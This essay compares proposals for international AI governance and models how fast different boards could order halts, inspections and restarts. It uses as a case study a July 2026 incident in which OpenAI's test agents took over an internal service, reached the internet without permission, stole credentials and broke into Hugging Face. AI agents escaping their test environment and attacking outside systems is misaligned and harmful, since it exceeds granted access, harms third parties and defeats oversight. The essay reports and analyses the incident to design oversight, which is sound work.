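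*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty article by article. Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let government AI safety institutes decide when a developer must pause. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) already has a founding agreement, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026.

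| | Superintelligence agreement | International AI Organization | Conditional safety treaty | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | As many states as possible, led by the US and China | Any state, perhaps starting with a small group | Must include the US and China | 29 founders, including China but not the US |
| Board | US and China at first; may expand | Frontier AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society; size open | Network of safety institutes; board open | Council; size open |
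| Voting rule | Consensus | Open | Open | Open |
| Who can start action | Technical body; any member can request an inspection | National regulators against companies; the organisation against countries | Safety institutes | Council |
| Who can stop it | The US or China alone | Open | Open, but governments must carry out a pause | Open |
| Companies and civil society | No seats; protection for whistleblowers | Civil society on the board; companies' role open | Private auditors check security and management | Open |

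### Two votes on superintelligence

The agreement would limit the computation that anyone may use to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Training with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Developers using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission and have to accept monitoring. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would rule out models that were close to the frontier in 2025.

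An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint a Director-General for a four-year term. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, a secretariat that tracks AI chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the technical limits. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body. The Council could invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

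If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change some rules immediately, including the training limits and the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. A government that wanted to end it sooner would have to veto it. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on day 31. If this were allowed, the Director-General could keep renewing a temporary measure indefinitely without the Council's approval.

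Scher and colleagues start with these two countries because most frontier AI development takes place there and no agreement would work without them. They also expect the agreement to adapt faster if few governments have to approve changes. Consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure, since either country could refuse to relax them. Because the two governments do not trust each other, each would use its own intelligence agencies to check compliance and would receive everything the technical body learned.

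The argument for a small council holds up well for routine business. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, two members will agree 90 per cent of the time, five members 77 per cent and ten members 60 per cent. Adding other powerful countries, as the draft allows, would reduce this advantage. But 5 per cent is far too low when a proposal targets a member's own developer. If that member has a 60 per cent chance of objecting and the other has a 5 per cent chance, even a council of two will agree only 38 per cent of the time.

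Under consensus, a government could also weaken the agreement by refusing to update its limits, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this computation falls by a factor of about three a year. If one country blocked a stricter limit for two years while that trend continued, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to build what once took 9 × 10^24. The agreement would ban the research behind such improvements, which should slow them down, but Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may be impossible to stop.

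### When a government vetoes a halt to its own developer

Suppose an American company is training a model that falls between the two limits. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre have both approved the run in writing, as the agreement requires. Halfway through, the technical body notices worrying abilities and orders a pause. The company persuades the US government that the tests are misleading. The government vetoes the order, so training continues.

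China would have few ways to respond within the agreement. It could raise a formal concern, which the United States would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. It could also ask the Council to find a violation, but the United States could probably block that too. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions and does not define "proactive". In any case, it is unclear what the violation would be, because the agreement gives the United States the right to veto the pause.

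China's inspectors could still block any later American training run of this size by refusing to approve it. That threat might discourage Washington from using its veto lightly, and American inspectors would have the same power over Chinese developers. But blocking later runs would not stop the one already under way, and if both sides retaliated, they could block all training of this size, including harmless projects.

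Under the remaining option, which the draft calls a "protective action", any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement could act alone. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, but it could eventually sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb a data centre. The Council would review the action, but China or the United States could probably block a finding against itself.

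Scher and colleagues argue that governments will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to set conditions on how they do it, such as a public statement of the targets and of what would end the action. That argument is reasonable for a secret project to build superintelligence, but much weaker when two governments disagree about test results from a project both had approved. In that case, the draft offers them few options between a week of correspondence and the use of force.

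Scher and colleagues model inspections of suspected sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, but theirs would need the Council's approval, which either of two members could also block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it. Under the proposal, the inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. The country would have to give them access within 24 hours of the Council's approval, but the Council has no deadline for giving it.

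If the suspected site were in a third country, the United States and China could agree by telephone to an inspection and have inspectors there the next day. If it were in the United States or China, that country could veto the inspection. The agreement partly offsets this with routine monitoring, which needs no request. Members would have to move their large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors could visit, and offer asylum to whistleblowers who revealed hidden clusters. The veto would therefore do the most damage if a government hid an entire site and nobody inside reported it.

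The drafters could reduce the problem by suspending a government's veto for 30 days when the technical body pauses a run in that government's country. The other Council member could still lift the pause, but it would have less reason to protect a rival's company. It might want the pause to continue for commercial reasons, so the technical body would need to publish a standard of evidence in advance.

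Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic measure that could deter withdrawal from the agreement, though they left it out of their draft. The two countries could build switches into their chip clusters that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. Either government could then impose a halt without the other's consent, but a false alarm could destroy a large part of a country's computing power.

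### What would other countries gain?

The United States and China would need other countries to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. For the halt to last decades, the agreement would have to cover nearly every country able to host a large data centre.

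In return, members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the agreement would lose access to them. Members without a Council seat would pay nothing towards the regular budget, because only Council members contribute. They could request inspections, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division of the technical body that defines banned research. They would also be safer if the agreement worked, which may matter most to a government that takes the danger seriously and has no frontier AI developers of its own.

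Once the United States and China agreed on an amendment, it would take effect for everyone. By contrast, in 1999 IAEA members adopted an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, and it had still not entered into force in 2026. Speed is useful here, but other governments would have very little control over the rules of a treaty they had signed.

Leaving would be difficult too. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and either disable its larger chip clusters or place them under Council-approved control. These are clusters above the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would also lose its chip-making equipment.

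A country that only uses AI might accept this. Countries that make chips or hope to train their own models would give up much more, and could reasonably demand a Council seat first. Scher and colleagues leave the final membership to negotiation and accept that states with significant power or leverage over AI may join. They also suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it does for nuclear sites. Taiwan would then have no formal say over rules that affected it more than almost anyone else.

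Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in most governments, with sanctions for those that hold out. But the agreement also relies on each government to police its own companies and researchers, and one that joined unwillingly could do this badly without openly breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, even in the United States and China.

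### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would have national regulators oversee the companies. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. For example, a country might have to license any company that trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The superintelligence agreement would ban training above the same threshold.

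The organisation would rely on its members for enforcement. They would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Haydn Belfield's proposal for an "IAEA for AI" similarly combines checks on national regulators with control over access to chips.

Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports, and the United States can ban airlines from a country whose oversight falls short. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt, without needing an international board to vote, after a Russian charter flight from the resort crashed in the Sinai. A national AI regulator could likewise halt a model at home within hours, while the international board spent months on certification.

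This makes the size of the board less important, but the regulator that has to act fastest is the one most likely to protect the company. It may be reluctant to halt a model that its government regards as a national success. The organisation could respond by withdrawing the country's certificate, but that would punish every AI company there for one company's fault. If the country were the United States, importers elsewhere would also lose products they depend on. A board would hesitate to do that under any voting rule, so it would need milder penalties as well.

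Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement harder to avoid by requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own laws before they can be certified. A government that wanted to spare an uncertified country would then have to change the law rather than do nothing. Trager and colleagues concede that this would take more political will at the start, and that if one of the key markets left, others might follow.

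The proposal calls for a board that includes countries with and without frontier AI industries, technical experts and civil society. It suggests reserving seats for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA does, and reassigning them as other countries catch up. It leaves open the number of seats and whether the organisation should be part of the UN, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies. A partnership might give companies votes. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, limits companies' influence by dividing its assembly into economic, social and environmental chambers with equal voting power.

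Trager and colleagues also leave the voting rule open, but they warn that powerful states may stay out unless they have extra influence. They list three ways to provide it: weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus, which in practice tends to favour the powerful. In May 2026 OpenAI proposed a US-led international body that would include China. China might more easily accept an American chair with the same single vote as other members than a United States with more votes, which could leave China permanently outvoted.

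### How many safety institutes should it take to order a pause?

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would depend more on technical judgement. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computation threshold and evaluate models above it during development. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, signatory governments would have to make sure its development paused. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management.

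The paper describes this as giving the institutes authority to pause development, but does not explain how many would have to agree. The number would make a great difference. When the paper was written in early 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes or something similar, while five Chinese institutions shared these functions. Suppose China chose one of the five to represent it, making eight institutes in total. Suppose also that each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous.

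| Who must find the risk unacceptable | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one institute | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| Only the institute in the developer's home country | 80% | 5% |
| Any five of the eight | 94% | Under 0.01% |
| All eight | 17% | Almost zero |

A majority looks best in this example because one institute's mistake is unlikely to decide the outcome. But the figures assume that the institutes judge independently. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests, which require deep access and security clearance, only on models developed in its own country. The others would then have to accept its results, and all eight votes could depend largely on one institute's judgment.

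The home institute is also part of a government that may want the model released. The treaty could give visiting evaluators from other institutes access to the tests, though this would increase the risk that they learned trade secrets. If the institutes could not agree on such access, they might let any two of them order a short pause while the others examined the evidence. With the same assumed error rates, the institutes would then pause a dangerous model over 99.9 per cent of the time and a safe one about 6 per cent of the time.

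Even a unanimous finding would need a government to enforce it. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the states and insist that the United States and China join. That gives each a veto in practice, although the treaty contains none. A government that ignored the institutes would at least be breaking a promise, while under the superintelligence agreement it could lawfully veto the same order.

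### A shared laboratory and votes for investors

Some researchers want governments to build the most powerful models themselves, in an international laboratory often called a "CERN for AI" after the European centre for particle physics. Scholefield and colleagues review three versions. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and a Multinational AGI Consortium those above 10^24. The third would take over where the risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, which its designers do not define in FLOP.

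The governments on the laboratory's board would oversee a project they also owned. They would have spent public money on it and might want results, which would make it harder for them to order a halt. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty, so outside evaluators could still find its models too dangerous. That safeguard would be stronger if the evaluators did not report to ministers who sat on the laboratory's board.

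Governments would also have to decide whether those who paid more should have more votes. Forethought, a research group, has studied Intelsat as a possible model. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and tied members' votes to their investment. Tying votes to investment gives the largest investors a reason to pay and to remain members, but it can leave the other members with little power.

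Suppose one country pays 60 per cent of a laboratory's costs and holds 60 per cent of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, it can decide everything alone. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs about 7 per cent more from other members, but it can still block anything they want. If the founders cap its votes at 40 per cent and divide the rest among the other members, it can no longer decide anything alone, but it can still block any decision that requires two-thirds of the votes.

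Votes based on investment may suit decisions about buildings and budgets, where the investors bear most of the loss from a mistake. They are poorly suited to decisions to halt work, because the country with the most votes would lose the most money from stopping, while a dangerous model could harm countries that had invested nothing.

### A UN panel that advises and a Chinese organisation that can decide

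The UN's scientific panel on AI avoids many of these disputes because it only advises governments, so a member who disagrees with its findings has less reason to block them. Its reports could also give an overseer evidence that did not come from a developer or its home government. But if the panel warned that a model was dangerous, someone else would have to decide what to do.

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

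The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization make up 15 per cent of the UN's members. They include China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries and a large group from Asia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States is not among them. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

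In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO's planned design with 14 other AI institutions and agreements shortly before its founders signed the July agreement. They gave one point for each of five features: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one, tying with two declarations for the lowest score. The agreement has since supplied a secretariat and a list of members, but news reports on the signing did not mention a voting rule. The choice of rule could matter a great deal. If all 29 founders had a Council seat, decisions required consensus and each founder had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, they would agree only 23 per cent of the time.

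Guey and colleagues also compared what each institution emphasised by adding its scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. The index is lopsided, since an institution that fully emphasised all five would score +1 rather than zero. The researchers also coded WAICO from statements about its purpose rather than its actions, and chose their 15 cases from more than a hundred. Still, the comparison suggests why the same countries may not want to join every body. WAICO is open to any state and puts development first, while several Western-led institutions admit only countries that share certain values.

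The international network of AI safety institutes belongs to the Western group, with membership based on shared values. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose needs both such a network and China, so the network would have to admit a Chinese institute on technical grounds, whatever its members thought of the Chinese government. WAICO includes China but has no authority over American developers.

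It is also unclear whether WAICO will oversee Chinese developers. Its founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" through international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The article does not mention any power to inspect a company or halt a model. If the Council later acquired such powers, China would face the same choice as the United States in the earlier example, between protecting its own developer and accepting a decision it had helped other countries make.

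## Which structure suits which decision about frontier AI?

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No international overseer existed, so the two companies decided themselves what to stop and when to restart it. They later published enough dates to work out when different kinds of board could have acted, and whether an order from the board would have changed anything.

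### From the first warnings to the restart

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last two rows draw on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the companies decided |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
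| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline and starts repairs |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | It also reports the attack to law enforcement |
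| 19 July | An alert at 12.03 p.m. reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping the tests at 5.37 p.m. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents attacked Hugging Face | It informs Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops training and running the research model that drove the attack |
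| 18 August | | OpenAI announces that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 28 August | | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |

Outside researchers have checked only part of this sequence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did up to 13 July but did not cover OpenAI's response. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the date of 16 July, but the dates of OpenAI's later decisions come mainly from the company's own account.

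OpenAI had warnings well before the break-in. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May, about 46 days before the break-in, and the alert of 27 June came 14 days before it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

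The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the break-in began on a Saturday. An overseer that worked only office hours would have lost up to two days each time.

### Estimated decision times for five designs

The five designs are a board of 35 states that votes by simple majority, a tripartite board of 85, a council of two states with a veto each, an independent committee of nine that can issue short-term orders unless a wider board objects, and a secretariat head with emergency powers. Each body would make the same four decisions: whether to order that records be preserved, carry out an inspection, impose a temporary halt, and permit a restart.

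The estimates are illustrations. They use the formula for decision time, with the same preparation for every design. The secretariat's staff need one hour to draft an order to preserve records or halt a system, and six hours to define an inspection. Before a restart, they spend ten days testing the developer's repairs. The other assumptions differ by design:

| Design | Convening for an urgent order | Debate on preserving records | Notice before a restart decision | Debate on a restart |
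|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of 35 states | 24 hours | 4 hours | 7 days | 1 day |
| Tripartite board of 85 | 72 hours | 10 hours | 14 days | 2 days |
| Council of two states | 12 hours | 6 hours | 1 day | 3 days |
| Committee of nine | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 day |
| Secretariat head | None | 1 hour | None | 1 day |

Inspections and halts take twice as much debate as an order to preserve records. The wider board may cancel the committee's urgent orders after they take effect, but it has two days to object to a restart before it happens. The two states debate for longer than one would expect from such a small group because each would consult its own intelligence agencies. Convening 35 states in 24 hours is optimistic but not absurd, since the IAEA's Board once met two days after the director general reported North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

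Adding up the parts gives these decision times:

| Design | Preserve records | Inspection | Temporary halt | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of 35 states | 29 hours | 38 hours | 33 hours | 18 days |
| Tripartite board of 85 | 83 hours | 98 hours | 93 hours | 26 days |
| Council of two states | 19 hours | 30 hours | 25 hours | 14 days |
| Committee of nine | 4 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | 14 days |
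| Secretariat head | 2 hours | 8 hours | 3 hours | 11 days |

The table leaves out the chance that a board says no. The figures for the two-state council apply only if neither government vetoes the decision, and the United States might well have used its veto to protect an American company.

Most of the difference comes from the time it takes to convene. If the 35 states could convene within 12 hours instead of 24, their decision time for a halt would fall from 33 hours to 21. Halving their debate instead would reduce it only to 29 hours.

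### A halt on 19 July

If the overseer had received OpenAI's alert when OpenAI's staff did, at 12.03 p.m. on 19 July, the secretariat head would have ordered a halt at 3.03 p.m. The committee would have ordered one at 5.03 p.m., 34 minutes before OpenAI began to stop the tests itself. The two states would have decided at lunchtime on 20 July, the 35 states that evening, and the tripartite board on the morning of 23 July.

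Even the secretariat head would have acted too late to prevent some of the damage, because agents had already stolen credentials for OpenAI's own infrastructure by 2.43 p.m. on 19 July. When an incident develops this fast, an international order cannot replace a developer's ability to stop its own systems.

A slower order could still have stopped other work with the same family of research models, as well as the test. OpenAI acted against the test within hours, but it did not report until 23 July that all work with those models had been shut down, and it found another version still running on 29 July. An order from the 35 states on the evening of 20 July could have covered the whole family more than two days before the first shutdown was complete. The gain might have been small, since OpenAI's list of key events contains no break-ins after 19 July.

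All of this assumes the overseer hears of the alert immediately. If it had learned of OpenAI's role from the public announcement on 21 July, the secretariat head's three-hour procedure would have produced an order about two days late. That delay is far longer than the two-hour difference between the secretariat head's procedure and the committee's.

With earlier notice, a board of any of the five designs could have ordered a halt by 1 July, ten days before the break-in. But on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test run, and they knew more about it than any board could have learned in a few hours. Delegates who heard that advice might have agreed with it.

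### Preserving records and inspecting OpenAI

On 16 July nobody outside OpenAI, and apparently nobody inside it, knew that the company was involved. An overseer therefore could not have singled it out for an order to preserve records, but could have sent the order to every frontier AI developer. Such an order requires little more than storage, so a mistake does little harm.

Timing matters because cleaning up after an attack can destroy evidence. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI's responders wiped and reinstalled compromised machines. This was a sensible way to remove an intruder, and OpenAI also preserved some of the files involved. A developer with something to hide could wipe its machines in the same way and preserve fewer files.

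An overseer could also have used a general order to ask developers to search their records for signs of the attack. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found an address belonging to OpenAI. If the overseer had passed such details to every developer on 16 July, OpenAI might have identified its agents up to four days earlier.

The right of access mattered more than speed for the inspection. OpenAI had chosen METR and Redwood Research, and their three researchers worked on its premises for a total of six days. Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, and their scope excluded its investigation process. They therefore could not judge why staff let the test run on 27 June or resumed testing on 7 July, the decisions an overseer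 would most want to understand.

After the incident, METR called for companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder. An overseer with inspection powers could set the scope of an investigation itself. The tripartite board needs 98 hours to order an inspection, a delay that would have done little harm once OpenAI had preserved the records.

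### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI could have taken longer to decide whether to resume testing, and doing so might have prevented the break-in. It took the compromised service offline on 5 July, finished its main repairs the next day and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet within a day of the restart.

If OpenAI had needed an overseer's permission to resume the tests and had applied on 6 July, the secretariat head would have decided on 17 July, the two states and the committee on 20 July, the 35 states on 24 July and the tripartite board on 1 August. Under all five designs, the tests would still have been paused when the break-in happened.

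This depends on somebody recognising that the incident of 5 July was serious enough to require permission. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication with one another was. The secretariat might also have missed the remaining weakness in its ten days of testing, and then the rule would only have delayed the break-in.

A restart rule also has a drawback, because it can delay cybersecurity tests that help developers find dangerous abilities before they release a model. Once OpenAI understood the danger, though, it accepted a longer delay than any restart time in the table, restarting its largest training run 39 days after tracing the attack. If an overseer had tested the repairs during those weeks, its approval need not have delayed the restart.

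OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders who doubted the new safeguards could not object beforehand. METR and Redwood Research said separately that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for weaknesses they had found in an earlier review.

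Permission to restart should cover a specific model in a specific test environment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a certificate based on a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements. A developer that gave its agents new tools or network access would have to report the change and, if it was large enough, apply again.

### How to divide the powers

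Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off between the harm from delay and the harm from a bad decision, applied to the July incident, suggests this division:

| Decision | Who decides | How long the decision lasts | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and budget | Board of 35 states, with advice from developers and other groups | Until the board changes it | Plenary |
| Preserving records | Secretariat head | 14 days | Committee of nine |
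| Inspection | Committee of nine | Until the inspectors report | Board of 35 |
| Temporary halt | Committee of nine, with at least five votes | 7 days unless the board renews it | Board of 35, and later judges |
| Restart after a serious incident | Committee of nine | Until the model or environment changes | Board of 35, within 2 days |

The secretariat head can order a halt two hours sooner than the committee, but the committee adds eight more opinions on an order that could cost a developer millions. In July, acting two hours sooner would not have prevented the theft of credentials at 2.43 p.m. One person's judgment is enough for an order to preserve records, because a mistake does little harm.

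The halt has to last longer than the board takes to decide whether to renew it. A 72-hour halt would be long enough for the 35-state board, which needs 33 hours to meet, but would expire 21 hours before the tripartite board could vote. Seven days leaves time for either board to meet late or ask for more evidence.

Because a halt that expires automatically favours the developer when delegates are absent, the board could let delegates vote remotely and count only the votes cast. Under the IAEA's quorum, 13 votes could then be enough to renew a halt. The rules should also stop the committee from reissuing an order on the same evidence, because otherwise the committee could extend a halt for months without the board's approval.

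Judges could review the order while it stayed in force, and award compensation if it turned out to be unjustified.

The broad board can also speed up emergency decisions without taking part in them. Since the incident, OpenAI has used automatic monitors that page its safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This works like a vote-to-stop rule with a pause as the default, and is ten times faster than the committee's procedure in the table.

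Even if a board of 35 took a year to turn such a rule into a standard for all developers, it could still do more to speed up halts than any emergency committee. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a safety pause but wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026).

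### Would the leading AI states accept it?

The United States and China could refuse to give a nine-member committee any power over their companies. So far Washington has preferred to leave control with the developers. The accord that technology executives signed in September, after President Trump brought them together, focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The industry is also divided, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

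A government may find a one-week halt easier to accept than a permanent loss of control. The founders could also require a double majority to renew a halt, so that states with little at stake could not prolong it by themselves. Suppose ten of the board's 35 seats belonged to the states with the most advanced AI and chip industries, and renewal required 18 votes, including at least six from those ten. The United States could then block a renewal with four allies among the ten. Under a simple majority, it would need 17 allies from the whole board.

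This protection would make halts more likely to lapse. If each member had an independent 60 per cent chance of supporting renewal, a simple majority of the board would renew a halt 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent under the double majority. That may be acceptable in return for American and Chinese membership, because the first week's halt would still go ahead. However, the group must have more than two members, because if it contained only the United States and China, each could veto renewal, as in the two-state council.

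These structures do not help if the leading states refuse to join under any voting rule. The other countries could still set standards for access to their markets and ask developers to preserve records voluntarily. But they could not reliably halt a training run in the United States, so calling their organisation an overseer of frontier AI would overstate its power.

### States without their own seat

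An order to halt work at OpenAI mainly requires US cooperation. But if other countries ignored the order, a developer might move its tests to a data centre abroad. Those countries also have to write the standards into their own laws, which they may be reluctant to do for a board that excludes them.

Constituency seats would give every country a representative. If the ten leading AI states had one seat each and the other 183 UN members shared the remaining 25, each shared seat would represent about seven countries, compared with 10.9 at the IMF in 2008. At ten minutes a call, a delegate could consult all seven in a little over an hour, well within the 24 hours before an urgent board meeting. Rotating the delegate's job among the seven would keep the largest from holding it permanently.

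These states would have no part in the committee's first order, but they would have a say within the week, when the board decided whether to renew it. They could also request an inspection or halt at any time, and would learn of any refusal through the committee's reports to the board.

This would not satisfy a government that wanted a vote on every halt, but that government would have more influence than it had in July, when governments had no formal role.

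### When the committee makes a mistake

A small committee can quickly make a wrong decision, and its order can affect far more people than members intended, as the American directive to Anthropic did in June.

Serious incidents are rare, so even a careful committee would order many unnecessary halts. Suppose it received 100 alerts a year, two of them serious. If it halted 80 per cent of the serious cases and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, it would order on average 1.6 justified halts and 4.9 unjustified ones, so about three halts in four would be mistakes. At seven days each, the unjustified halts would delay developers by about five weeks in total. That delay is tolerable if the serious cases could cause a disaster, but not if most of them would have led only to embarrassment and an apology.

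The committee could make fewer mistakes by issuing narrower orders. In the July case, it could have halted the cybersecurity tests and the research models involved without interrupting ChatGPT. It could also begin by preserving records and asking the developer to explain, unless the system was still causing damage.

Nine members protect against individual errors better than one does. If each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a halt, at least five will do so only 2 per cent of the time. But that figure holds only if they judge independently, and all nine would read the same staff briefing. If that briefing were misleading, most of them would probably make the same mistake. They should therefore hear directly from the developer and from a technical adviser who did not help to prepare the case, even if each speaks for only ten minutes.

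Members may also have interests of their own. The supervisors who rejected the Danske Bank findings had reason to fear a strict precedent, and experts who hope to work for a developer might fear one too. The overseer could appoint the nine members for single three-year terms and replace three each year. A company or government that chose every new member would then need two years to gain a majority, so the board would have time to notice. No member should come from the home country of the developer whose case the committee is considering, and the committee should publish each member's vote.

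Rotating members who serve for three years will lack the experience of permanent officials, and their successors may inherit unfinished investigations. The secretariat would gain influence as a result, much as IMF staff gain influence over directors who leave after two years.

### Orders without monitoring or enforcement

In July, the overseer would have had nothing to act on until a company informed it, because OpenAI's own tools produced the alert on 19 July and Hugging Face found the break-in by itself.

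Even the American government may depend on what companies choose to tell it. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because of the model's hacking abilities, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The founders could begin with incident reporting, because companies and scientists largely agree on it. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman wanted rapid and accurate incident reporting, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed verification systems that let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The overseer could require developers to send it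 a copy of every highest-priority alert at the same time as their own staff receive it.

Monitoring of this kind is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Developers that skip monitoring save money and time, which is a good reason to make it a standard for all of them. An overseer would also need spot checks, because a company could make its alarms less sensitive to reduce the number of reports it had to make.

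Enforcement would still depend on national governments. In July OpenAI wanted to stop its agents, so an order to do so would have met little resistance. But a company that disagreed with the committee could refuse, and its home government might support it. Other members could then restrict the company's products or its supply of chips, but neither restriction would stop a model already running in the company's own data centre. Founders could strengthen enforcement by requiring each member, before it takes a seat, to name an authority that can enforce a halt at any hour and to rehearse a halt with its developers every year. The rehearsals would measure the time between the committee's order and the halt, which the decision times in the table leave out.
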